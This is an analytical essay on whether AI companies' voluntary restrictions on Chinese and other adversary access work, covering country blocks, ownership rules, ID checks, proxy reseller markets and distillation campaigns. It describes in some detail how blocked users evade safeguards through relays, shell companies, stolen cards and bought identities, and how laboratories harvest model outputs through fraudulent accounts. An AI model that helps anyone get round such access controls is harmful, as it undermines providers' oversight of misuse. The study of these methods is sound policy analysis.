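# Do voluntary company restrictions on adversary access to AI work?

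## What a voluntary access restriction is and how to judge it

A voluntary access restriction is a company's refusal to serve certain customers that goes beyond what the law requires. Several artificial intelligence (AI) companies have adopted one. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, lists the countries and territories where it supports its service and warns that people who use it elsewhere, or offer it to others there, may lose their accounts. ChatGPT is unavailable in China. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, also refuses any firm more than half owned by companies from an unsupported country, wherever the firm operates. These restrictions target adversaries, meaning states, or bodies under their control, that the company or its government treats as security threats. For AI companies, these have mostly been China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The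 practice is older than AI. Exporters turn away buyers they distrust, and laboratories that make DNA to order check what customers ask for.

People disagree about whether these refusals achieve anything. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that Chinese law can force firms to hand over data and cooperate with intelligence services, whatever the people inside them would prefer, so selling to such a firm may mean selling to the state. But Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that government export controls on AI teach foreigners that American AI is unreliable and send them to Chinese models that anyone can download. That objection seems even stronger against a refusal by one company, since the customer can also go to the company's American competitors.

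### Where the law stops

An access restriction is voluntary if the company could legally serve the customer it turns away. A chipmaker that refuses to sell to a firm on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to which exports need a licence, is complying with the law. If it turns down an unlisted firm because it distrusts the owners, and has no evidence that would legally oblige it to refuse, the restriction is voluntary.

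A company's list of unsupported countries usually mixes legally required restrictions with voluntary ones. US sanctions forbid most business with Iran and North Korea, so an American company has little choice there. Companies did have a choice about China, because the Commerce Department had long held that remote use of cloud software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department first departed from that position in June 2026, with an order to Anthropic about its two newest models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule that then required licences for chips in data centres that lend large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered firms.

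Government requests are hard to classify as voluntary or mandatory. According to Mayer Brown, in the same month as the order to Anthropic, another American developer released new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company could presumably have declined, so the restriction was legally voluntary. But it had just seen a competitor receive a binding order, so it is hard to say how much of the restraint was its own choice.

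### How a seller can turn a customer away

Most leading American models are hosted, meaning they run on computers that the developer or a partner controls. Customers send requests and get answers without holding a copy of the model. They can log in to a website or app, send requests from their own software through an application programming interface (API), or buy access through a cloud company that resells the model alongside its own services. When Anthropic brought back its Fable 5 model in July 2026, it started with its own website and developer platform and promised to add Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as it could.

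At each of these points the seller can check the buyer. It can ask for a phone number at sign-up and read the internet address of each connection. It can also reject the payment card. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that users will be blocked if they pay with a method from outside its list of supported countries. A country block is a refusal based on signs like these. The signs can be wrong, and OpenAI's help page tells travellers that they may still see an unsupported-country error after they return home. A proxy service, which passes blocked users' requests to a model and hides where they come from, can also make a user in one country look like a customer in another.

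Sellers can go further with business customers by running know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes such checks for companies that rent out computing power, but notes that a customer refused by one provider can split its work among several others. Resale also makes checking harder because the reseller holds the account and the billing records, so the developer has to rely on the reseller's checks.

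Unlike most sellers, the provider of a hosted model can still control how it is used after the sale. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, explains this by distinguishing software as information from software as a tool. A developer that releases the model file gives away information that it cannot take back and that the recipient can pass on. If it keeps the file and lets people use the model as a tool, it can monitor their use, block those who break the rules, and remove a capability that turns out to be dangerous.

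The June 2026 order tested how far a seller's control over access goes. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everybody because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. A seller can therefore cut off all its customers at once, but it may be unable to exclude only the few it means to. An ordinary country block is somewhat easier to enforce, because an internet address can indicate where a user is but not the user's nationality.

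Physical dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, by contrast get most of their scrutiny before they ship. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), exporters of AI chips mostly collect documents (name, address, incorporation date, declared affiliations, financial statements) to make sure that a buyer is not a front. After shipping, the seller can hold back spare parts and repairs but normally has no access to the goods, and the buyer can resell them. Goods are easier to control than software in one respect, because a smuggled chip cannot be copied the way software can. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) finds export controls reasonably effective for objects that officials can trace and much less so for code that anyone can copy, and gives the failed American attempt to restrict encryption software in the 1990s as the example.

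An open-weight model has neither safeguard. Its developer publishes the weights, the trained parameters that determine how the model behaves, and anyone can download and run it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts such models, including Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese DeepSeek R1, at the open end of a scale that begins with systems no outsider can use. If a hosted model proves dangerous, its developer can patch or withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that open weights spread quickly and permanently, that nobody can monitor them centrally, and that users can easily disable their safeguards. A developer that publishes a model's weights can therefore no longer restrict access to it, and other companies' customers can use it as a replacement that no one can withdraw.

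Closing a customer's account on a hosted model does not undo distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it picks up some of the stronger model's abilities. Even if the seller closes the account the day it notices, the buyer keeps the outputs it has already received and any model it trained on them.

### What a company may be trying to do

Whether a restriction works depends on its purpose, and companies seldom have only one. The simplest purpose is to deny the adversary the product altogether. A more modest one is to delay the adversary, who will eventually get something as good, so that others have time to prepare. A company may also settle for raising the adversary's costs, so that a military laboratory, for example, has to pay a middleman's markup for a service it could soon lose.

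The other two aims concern the company itself. It may want to avoid complicity, such as having its product help an army write intrusion software, even if the army could buy a similar product elsewhere. It may also want to protect its business from distillation or from the anger of its own government. Anthropic combines several of these aims in its 2025 statement. It warns of applications that end up serving adversary militaries and intelligence services, and of Chinese firms using Claude to advance their own AI and compete with American and allied companies.

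One policy can meet some of these aims and fail others. A block that half the excluded users get around with a proxy service does a poor job of denying access, but it raises their costs, and the company can fairly claim that it did not choose to serve them. A block that nobody evades but that sends every customer to a competitor spares the company complicity, but it denies the adversary nothing, loses the company revenue and might strengthen the competitor. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) credits the absence of ChatGPT and other American products with spurring the growth of Chinese models from Alibaba and Baidu. That is plausible, but China might well have kept ChatGPT out even if OpenAI had wanted to come in, because it makes every public-facing AI service pass a security assessment and file with its internet regulator before launch.

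### The denied share

Two things drain a restriction. Leakage is use of the restricted product by those it was meant to exclude. Substitution is the excluded customers' switch to a rival product that serves them about as well. Let *l* be the share of the excluded customers' demand that leaks through, and let *s* be the share of the remaining demand that finds an equal substitute. The part that goes without is then

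denied share = (1 − *l*)(1 − *s*).

If 40% of demand leaks through the restriction and 70% of the rest shifts to substitutes, the restriction denies 18% of demand (0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18). The table varies the two shares. Its figures are illustrations, not estimates for any company.

| Case | *l* | *s* | Denied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 0.7 | 18% |
| Tighter customer checks | 0.1 | 0.7 | 27% |
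| Rivals join the restriction | 0.4 | 0.2 | 48% |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.2 | 72% |

With leakage (*l*) at 40% and substitution (*s*) at 70%, cutting leakage to 10% takes a lot of work and raises the denied share by only nine points. Persuading enough rivals to join to cut substitution to 20% raises it by thirty. The denied share is (1 − *l*)(1 − *s*), so each point off leakage adds 1 − *s* points, here 0.3, while each point off substitution adds 1 − *l*, here 0.6. Reducing whichever is larger therefore gains more per point. If substitution stayed at 70%, even a block with no leakage would deny only 30%.

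Governments have a version of *s* in their own rules. US export law recognises "foreign availability" when a country can get an item of comparable quality from a non-US source in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective, according to *Foreign availability described*, published by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS counts an item as available if the country makes it at home or can get it from a third country. Scholars of economic warfare reason in much the same way. Under one definition cited in *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020), a good is strategic only when buyers barely respond to its price and have no ready substitute.

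Whether a replacement is "equal" depends on what the customer needs it for. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, was about the best replacement for American models that a blocked customer could download that summer. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports British and American government tests of K3 on attacks against 41 recent software flaws. K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for about twenty of the flaws on average. On a simulated company network, K3 completed the intrusion once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. So for a hacking unit *s* was well below 1 that July, while a firm that wanted a translation tool might hardly have noticed the difference. The testers had switched off the closed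 models' safeguards, so the gap between K3 and what an ordinary customer could buy was smaller than these scores suggest.

For other abilities there is no gap. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to produce code that exploited a software flaw, which led to the June order. When Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including several of its own older ones and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, all eight could do it. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but this is the right kind of test because it measures one ability and checks who else already has it.

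Traffic figures are a poorer guide. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a platform that passes developers' requests to many models, in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. That shows how many people find the Chinese models good enough or cheap enough, but not how many of them would have paid for Claude if Anthropic had let them. They also emphasize that the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released a new open model the day after the June order, but a model released within a day was already trained, so the order can have influenced only the marketing and perhaps the release date.

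The formula measures demand rather than danger, so it gives a thousand students the same weight as one intelligence service with the same total usage. Leakage and substitution also interact. If a laboratory gets through a block and distils the model it reaches, it can create a substitute that others in its country can use without evading anything, so a small *l* today can lead to a larger *s* next year.

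### Delay

A restriction that doesn't permanently deny adversaries an ability may still delay them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) measures delay as the time until a given actor can use an adequate substitute for the withheld ability. In the model, each route to a substitute (theft, distillation, access through intermediaries, a rival's release) has its own rate, meaning its chance of succeeding per unit of time. The rates add up, and the expected wait is one divided by their sum. Commey's starting values, which are model inputs rather than measurements, give sophisticated adversaries a combined rate of 0.95 a year, or an expected wait of about 1.05 years, and ordinary defenders a rate of 0.70, or about 1.43 years.

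Because the rates from each route add up, closing one route helps less than one might hope. If intermediaries supplied a third of the adversary's rate, shutting all of them down would lengthen the wait from 1.05 years to about 1.6. This estimate is generous because it assumes the adversary would not put more effort into the routes still open.

Commey's main result is that withholding a model gives adversaries an advantage in access when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. This is a serious objection to keeping a model from the public, but a weaker one to blocking particular countries, because defenders elsewhere can still buy access. The defenders a country block delays are mostly inside the blocked countries, such as a Chinese hospital trying to secure its network.

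### Why the other firm sells

The largest gain in the table came from rivals joining in, but rivals can gain by free-riding, which means selling where another company holds back. In the example below, two firms with equally good products each decide whether to sell to an adversary's customers. The payoffs are invented and combine revenue with whatever a firm gains when the adversary actually goes without, such as fewer copied models and a safer world to do business in. Each cell gives firm A's payoff and then firm B's.

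| | B sells | B restricts |
|---|---|---|
| A sells | 10, 10 | 20, 0 |
| A restricts | 0, 20 | 15, 15 |

If B sells, A gets 10 by selling and nothing by restricting, because the customers go to B and the adversary is no worse off. If B restricts, A gets 20 by selling and 15 by restricting. A does better by selling either way, and B faces the same choice. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sell and get 10, though each would get 15 if both restricted.

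Repeated dealing can change the outcome. Suppose the firms face the same choice every year, and each restricts until the other sells, then sells every year after that. A firm that sells first gains 5 in the first year (20 instead of 15) and loses 5 in every later year (10 instead of 15). With these numbers, restraint holds as long as each firm values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. Each firm also has to see what the other is doing, which is hard in AI. A company whose rival's model turns up in Chinese hands cannot easily tell whether the rival sold it or someone got access through a proxy service.

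Reputation raises a firm's payoff from restricting. If the trust it earns from its government and its other customers by holding back is worth more than 5, the firm will restrict whenever it expects its rival to. Above 10, it will restrict whatever the rival does. A legal penalty for selling, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, has the same two thresholds. A company that already restricts itself may want such a law, partly because it costs the company little and binds its competitors. Anthropic called for strong export controls in the same statement that tightened its own rule, and after the June order it asked for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

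None of these remedies works on a Chinese developer selling to Chinese customers. It loses nothing when its own government gets a good model, American law does not cover its sales at home, and it could not risk a reputation for refusing Beijing. If its model is good enough, the two American firms can both restrict access and still not get the 15 each, because the adversary has a good model anyway.

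## Country blocks on ChatGPT and Claude

China, Russia and Iran have been off OpenAI's list of supported countries since ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, used archived copies to track which countries the list excluded and when. Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and Cameroon were also missing until OpenAI added them during 2023, so the early list excluded more than adversaries. The checks were light, because a user needed an internet address and a phone number in a permitted country to open an account, and people in blocked countries could buy both.

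The list also covered OpenAI's API, but developers in China evidently got through, because OpenAI kept detecting their requests. On 9 July 2024, OpenAI took further steps to block that traffic.

### From a country list to identity checks

A country list restricts customers only by location. The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group could buy Claude because Singapore is a supported country. In September 2025 Anthropic barred such purchases, on paper, with a rule against firms more than half owned from unsupported countries. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*, the rule also applies to customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) adds that indirect ownership counts. If a Shanghai company owns 80% of a holding company in Dubai, and the holding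 company owns 70% of a firm in Singapore, the Singapore firm cannot buy Claude. A firm with a single 45% Chinese shareholder still can, even if no other shareholder can outvote it.

From April 2026 Anthropic also asked some users to prove their identity with a government photo ID and a live selfie. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, calls Claude the first major consumer AI service to check identity this closely. But Anthropic asks only when it has flagged an account or the user wants to do certain things, so the check mostly reaches people it already has some reason to look at. When Qian wrote, she could still use Claude from mainland China and had not triggered a check.

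Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* (2026) relays a July 2026 Financial Times report that some of China's largest technology companies still had access to Claude. The payments company Ant reportedly gave employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reimbursed engineers who bought personal subscriptions. Other companies reached Claude through foreign subsidiaries that used cloud services, including Microsoft's Azure.

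The existing rules already forbade all of this. The ownership rule covered Ant's Singapore entity if, as seems likely, Ant owned most of it, and the country list covered ByteDance's engineers. But ten months after adopting the ownership rule, Anthropic still could not reliably tell who was behind an account, and for customers on Azure it presumably had to rely on Microsoft to check. It responded by improving detection, closing accounts and acting against the proxy services that relay requests from China. The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic was already blocking payments from Chinese banks.

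### Who imposed the ban

Some accounts describe these blocks as American law. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, writes in *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) that the US government bars users and companies in China from tools like Claude and ChatGPT. It calls the middlemen a way around export controls.

This is wrong as a general statement. The closest thing to such a ban was the June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That order applied to foreign access in general (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*), so it shut out users in London as well as Shanghai. It did not cover OpenAI's models and lasted only eighteen days.

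The workarounds at Ant and ByteDance reportedly broke Anthropic's terms of service but no US or Chinese law, according to Free Press Journal. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it is "the only frontier AI company that restricts sales to PRC-controlled companies" (PRC is the People's Republic of China). That claim would be hard to make if the law required its competitors to do the same.

A Chinese firm that uses Claude through its Singapore office seems to risk little more than losing the account. Resellers face more legal risk because, as Qian points out, most of them skip the registration and security assessment that China requires of public AI services, and some pay for accounts with stolen credit cards.

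### How much the first block leaked

Bao and colleagues tested whether the early block kept scientists from using ChatGPT. They had no access to OpenAI's account records, so they looked for traces of ChatGPT in the abstracts of preprints, which researchers post online before a journal accepts them. Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate", and underused others. The researchers collected 5,000 pre-ChatGPT abstracts from the biology and medicine servers bioRxiv and medRxiv, and 20,000 from arXiv, which hosts mostly computer science, physics and mathematics. They had ChatGPT polish each abstract, then trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions.

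The classifier averages the probabilities from four standard text-classification methods and labels an abstract as ChatGPT-assisted if the average exceeds one half. On abstracts outside its training data, it was right 97% of the time for bioRxiv and medRxiv and 94% for arXiv. The researchers also tested it on 70 published abstracts whose authors had declared using AI for the writing, mixed with older abstracts from the same journals. It was right 99% of the time on this set, compared with 62% for the commercial detector GPTZero.

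They then ran it on 233,997 preprints from bioRxiv and medRxiv and 106,357 from arXiv, posted between spring 2019 and March 2024. By August 2023 it labelled about 12.6% of them as ChatGPT-assisted. The share was 22.29% among preprints from China, compared with 11.07% among those from countries where OpenAI permitted ChatGPT. China's first major legal chatbot, Baidu's Ernie Bot, opened to the public only on 31 August, so it cannot account for the difference.

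The table shows the gap in use between prohibited and permitted countries in percentage points, adjusted for field and month. A positive number means more use where OpenAI prohibited ChatGPT. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| Preprints compared | 30 Nov 2022 to 5 Feb 2023 | 30 Nov 2022 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| bioRxiv and medRxiv | 0.0 (0.9) | +7.9 (0.7) |
| arXiv | −2.1 (1.3) | +2.2 (0.8) |
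| Asian countries where English is not an official language | −0.7 (1.1) | +2.2 (0.8) |

The paper's abstract reports "7.7% higher usage in restricted countries". *Where There's a Will There's a Way* (Price, 2025) reproduces the journal version's abstract, which keeps the figure. The 7.7% must mean percentage points. For biology and medicine, the estimated gap is 7.9 points if a preprint counts as coming from a blocked country only when all its authors work in one, 7.5 points if only the first author's country counts, and 7.7 points if only the last author's does. A relative difference of 7.7% would mean about 12% use in blocked countries against 11% elsewhere, but use in China alone was twice the 11%. The figure also applies only to biology and medicine; the gap on arXiv was two to three points.

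Bao and colleagues conclude that the restrictions were ineffective in science. Their data show that many people got around the block, but cannot rule out that it had some effect.

A block can hardly make people want ChatGPT more, so if Chinese scientists used it twice as much as others despite the block, they must already have wanted it more. The likely reason is language. Kousha, of Wolverhampton Business School, studied 1,759 academic publications that acknowledged ChatGPT up to August 2024. About two thirds of the corresponding authors were from non-English-speaking countries, and about 80% of the acknowledgments concerned editing and proofreading. The average for permitted countries, which include the United States and Britain, is therefore a poor guide to how much Chinese scientists would have used ChatGPT without a block.

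The researchers anticipated this objection, so they compared Asian countries where English is not an official language, such as China and South Korea. Use was still 2.2 points higher where OpenAI prohibited it, and they took this as a sign that the block had not held back much hidden demand. But the same objection applies to this comparison. If demand were equal across these countries, use in the blocked ones should be the same or lower. The higher use suggests that demand was not equal, so how much use the block suppressed remains unknown.

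Subtracting the classifier's false alarms lowers the Chinese share from 22% to about 20%. As a rough estimate, if a quarter of Chinese abstracts would have gone through ChatGPT without a block, about 80% of the demand got past the block. If 40% would have, half did. Both rates are high, but at the lower one the block still turned away as many scientists as it let through.

More than 80% of the preprints from blocked countries came from China, and nearly all the rest came from Russia and Iran. The comparison is therefore mostly between China and countries that weren't blocked, so the estimate includes the effects of anything peculiar to Chinese science in 2023, such as pressure to publish in English.

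The first ten weeks offer the cleanest test, because ChatGPT was the only major public chatbot until Google released Bard on 6 February 2023. In that period, scientists in blocked countries used it no more than others, and on arXiv perhaps less. When preprints were assigned to countries by their last author, the arXiv gap was 2.9 points and statistically significant. Most of this gap is probably measurement error, not evidence that the block worked until people found ways around it. Among arXiv preprints from before ChatGPT existed, the classifier wrongly flagged 4.5% of those from permitted countries and 2.8% of those from blocked ones, a difference of 1.7 points in the same direction.

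The measure also doesn't distinguish a scientist who borrowed an account for an afternoon to polish an abstract from one who used ChatGPT every day. It misses programming, the main use in the later struggle over Claude. The last preprints date from March 2024, before OpenAI's July cut-off and well before Anthropic's ownership rule and identity checks, so the study measures leakage through a block that checked a phone number and an internet address.

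Figures on AI use by country cannot show how well the later controls worked, because a Chinese user who gets around the block is counted in another country. Qian notes that Singapore, which has fewer people than New York City, led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026. Some of that use is surely local, since Singapore has plenty of programmers and company headquarters of its own, but how much of the rest comes from China is unknown.

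### The resale market

By 2026, blocked users in China could pay a reseller for access instead of getting around the block themselves. The resellers run proxy services, which Chinese developers call transfer stations, and many accept yuan through Alipay or WeChat. They advertise openly, and developers keep public rankings of the larger ones by price and reliability.

Qian reports that one yuan usually buys a dollar's worth of tokens, the chunks of text by which AI companies charge. At about seven yuan to the dollar, that is about 14% of the official price. Across the market, prices are 70–90% below the official ones.

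Estimates of the market's size are rough and do not agree:

- One occupant of an office building in Beijing's Haidian district told a reporter that six of its roughly 30 tenants were selling access to Claude and other models, according to The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*.
- IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026), which passes on a South Korean newspaper's account of that reporting, puts the number of such businesses at tens of thousands nationwide.
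- Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, gives 80,000 relay servers in the headline and "over 10,800" in the summary. The two figures presumably count different things.

All of these count sellers or servers, and a server might handle one hobbyist or a whole company. None measures how much the customers use Claude, which is needed to estimate leakage.

Chainalysis surveyed 100 proxy services and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, which track an ordinary currency such as the dollar. The company sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency and so has an interest in crypto appearing important here, but its own figure implies that most of the services did not accept it. Chainalysis also found that payments from wallets it suspects of Chinese links rose above normal in the days after American companies released new models. It acknowledges that the data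 cannot confirm the cause. If the buyers wanted the new models, they did not consider the models available at home equally good.

Qian attributes the low prices to three sources of profit. First, resellers get access cheaply, for example by splitting flat-rate subscriptions among many customers or buying other people's unused allowance. Some accounts are paid for with stolen credit cards and cost the reseller almost nothing. Second, some resellers give customers a cheaper model than the one they paid for. Third, resellers keep the requests and answers that pass through their servers, which are valuable as training data. Several Chinese developers told Qian's sources or wrote publicly that this data is the main source of profit, though nobody has verified that resellers sell it systematically.

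A Chinese programmer who buys from a reseller pays less money than an American who buys from Anthropic, which undercuts the more modest aim of raising the adversary's costs. The block did not cause all of that discount, since flat-rate subscriptions and stolen cards would attract resellers in any country. But it gave resellers many customers who could not buy directly from Anthropic.

Closing accounts does limited damage to this trade because few businesses run all of it. Some supply accounts, others run the relay, and others sell to the public. When Anthropic shuts down a batch of accounts, the relay operator buys more, and Qian estimates that a replacement can be running within hours. IANS describes a more expensive method, in which resellers set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud. These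 customers are harder to cut off because on paper they are legitimate foreign firms.

Stricter identity checks raise the price of an account, but they also create a market for other people's identities. Qian cites Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scanned people's irises, where traders sold scans from Cambodia and Kenya for under $30. She expects a similar trade in selfies. A selfie sold to open a Claude account can later be used to open a fraudulent bank account, she points out, and the person pictured has to deal with the consequences.

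The block also makes it harder for Anthropic to detect misuse. When a request comes through a relay, Anthropic sees the relay operator's account and not the person who wrote the request. One account may carry dozens of unrelated users, and one user's requests may be spread over several accounts. Qian argues that Anthropic's system for finding suspicious patterns across conversations works much less well on this traffic. If China were a supported country, a determined attacker could still hide behind a relay, but would have far fewer ordinary users to blend in with.

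### What the buyer actually gets

A buyer cannot check which model answers. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany audited 17 of these services, and Qian reports that they found widespread model swapping. One service sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37.00% on a medical test, compared with 83.82% for the model through Google's own API.

If the real Gemini is as accurate through a relay as it is through Google, at most 44% of the answers can have come from it (37 ÷ 83.82), even if every other answer was wrong. If the substitute model got a fifth of the questions right, the limit falls to about 27%. This was one product on one test, and probably among the worse cases, since Qian chose it to illustrate the problem. Still, it means the number of people in China paying for Claude overstates the leakage. If 40% of the excluded demand goes to resellers and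 they send a third of those requests to another model, true leakage is 27% of the excluded demand.

Users face other losses too. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes frequent complaints on Chinese social media from people whose Claude accounts Anthropic suspended without warning, despite their precautions. Resellers who rotate accounts also interrupt the caching that makes long sessions cheap, so customers pay again for text the model has already processed. Everything a customer sends, including a company's source code, ends up on the server of a stranger who has an incentive to sell it.

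These drawbacks probably deter some customers more than others. A student polishing an essay risks little by using a reseller, but a weapons laboratory would be reckless to send its work through one, so the exposure of data may keep out some of the users Anthropic most wants to exclude. But such a laboratory has the money to avoid resellers. Qian found that some developers had built their own relays to protect their privacy, and Ant, with its Singapore accounts, apparently got the genuine product without a reseller. The block seems to affect people with little money and few connections most, and they are also the least likely to be working for the Chinese military.

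### China moves against the resellers

The resellers' offices, customers and payment channels are largely in China, where Anthropic has no power. As long as the Chinese government tolerated them, Anthropic could only close accounts. In the spring of 2026, Qian judged that the government was not especially motivated to stop Chinese developers from using American models. Small resellers mostly went unpunished for operating without registration, though larger ones ran a greater risk.

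That began to change on 8 June, when the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, published a warning about transfer stations. Xinhua (新华网) carried it as *“AI中转站”，风险要防范* (2026). The ministry acknowledged that the services were cheap and convenient and filled a gap in the market. But it warned that some stations keep users' data and sell it to other model developers, some pass off weak models as strong ones, and some hide malicious code that can take over a customer's computer. It said others send data abroad without the security assessment that Chinese law requires, which could expose trade secrets and even state secrets. It asked the public to report any stations that were stealing state secrets.

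The notice also mentioned a nationwide campaign by the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, against abuses in AI applications. Two weeks later, China News Service (中新网) ran the headline *AI中转站，面临整治“风暴”* (2026), which described transfer stations as facing a "storm" of enforcement.

The Chinese ministry's warning about relay services concerns data leaving the country and customers being cheated. The ministry did not tell people to stop using American AI, but it advised them to choose officially authorised platforms. Anthropic and OpenAI authorise nobody to serve mainland China, so in practice this mostly means Chinese models. Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*, reported the warning as a caution to developers, who are the resellers' main customers.

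If the campaign continues, it could reduce leakage more than anything Anthropic has done, because the police can visit offices in Haidian in person. It would also push the same customers towards Chinese developers. In terms of the denied share, *l* would fall but *s* might rise, so American companies would get a tighter block without necessarily denying China much more.

### Who gained

Anthropic's American competitors could gain most easily from its ban on Chinese-owned companies. If Anthropic's July 2026 statement is accurate, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could legally buy from any other leading American developer. Anthropic has an interest in presenting itself as the strictest company, but no competitor appears to have adopted an equivalent rule in the ten months after it announced the ban. One commentator quoted in Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*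 (2025) had expected the ban to raise the question of whether others should follow.

Competitors also gained by enforcing similar rules less strictly. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that Chinese users can generally keep a ChatGPT account, while Anthropic suspends people who take the same precautions. OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude China, but a programmer who loses a Claude account can often move to ChatGPT the same day. A company can thus benefit from a competitor's restraint without openly selling to users in China. Outsiders would find it difficult to tell whether the company was choosing to enforce its rules less strictly or was worse at detection.

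Companies that build products on the models could also give blocked users access. The Information reported that developers in China could use Anthropic's and Google's models through Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several companies, until Cursor cracked down. Before then, Cursor could earn money from customers Anthropic had turned away.

An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times in September 2025 that the ownership rule would cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", Dawn reported. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the figure, and the company had an interest in making the loss look substantial. It could afford the loss in any case. That same week it announced that it had raised $13 billion, and it said it had more than 300,000 business customers. Anthropic also recovered some of the lost revenue, since ByteDance's engineers were paying for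 their subscriptions and resellers have to buy at least part of what they sell.

The gains to Chinese developers are harder to trace. The clearest case is Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem*, Alibaba barred its employees from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and told them to delete all Claude models. The ban followed reports that Claude Code contained hidden code that could flag users in China or with links to a Chinese laboratory. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said the code was a March experiment against account abuse and distillation, and that stronger safeguards had since replaced it. The ban gives Alibaba's employees a reason to use Qwen regardless of its quality, and other Chinese companies with trade secrets may also decide against using Claude.

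Some customers also use Chinese models without knowing it. According to Qian, some resellers secretly answer requests for Claude with the Chinese models Qwen or GLM, and customers tend to notice only when a complex task goes wrong. Chinese models are therefore already close to an equal substitute for simple work, but in 2026 they were not for programming. IANS reports that Chinese scholars and engineers still preferred Claude to domestic models for writing code and were eager to test each new version, which is why so many of them were willing to buy it from a reseller who might be reading everything they sent.

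## Chinese developers training on American models' outputs

Some of the resellers' customers are Chinese AI laboratories. A handful of them may weaken a block more than all the programmers combined, because a laboratory can train a model on the answers it collects, and everyone else in China can then use that model. A block that stopped 99% of Chinese users could still lose much of its value if the remaining 1% included three or four capable laboratories.

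Distillation originally meant something narrower. In the 2015 version, by Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google, a weaker "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" model assigns to each possible answer. Companies that sell hosted models do not expose enough of those probabilities, so outsiders have to train on the models' text alone. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" would be a better name for this practice, and that AI researchers everywhere depend on it.

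A laboratory can collect a stronger model's finished answers, but for hard problems it would rather have the reasoning trace, which is the working the model writes out before it answers. American developers now mostly hide these traces. A laboratory can also ask the stronger model to grade its own model's attempts, then use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat its better attempts. None of this is illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict it when the aim is to build a competing model.

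### The campaigns Anthropic reported

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) from Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports very different exchange totals for the three developers.

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for just over 150,000 exchanges. Its accounts had Claude grade answers against rubrics, reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers, and rewrite answers to politically sensitive questions to pass Chinese censorship. The accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic says it traced them to particular researchers through request metadata.

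Moonshot accounted for over 3.4 million exchanges, mostly on coding, tool use and the multi-step work that AI agents do. It spread the exchanges over hundreds of accounts of different types, which made them harder to link to one another. Anthropic attributed them to Moonshot because their metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

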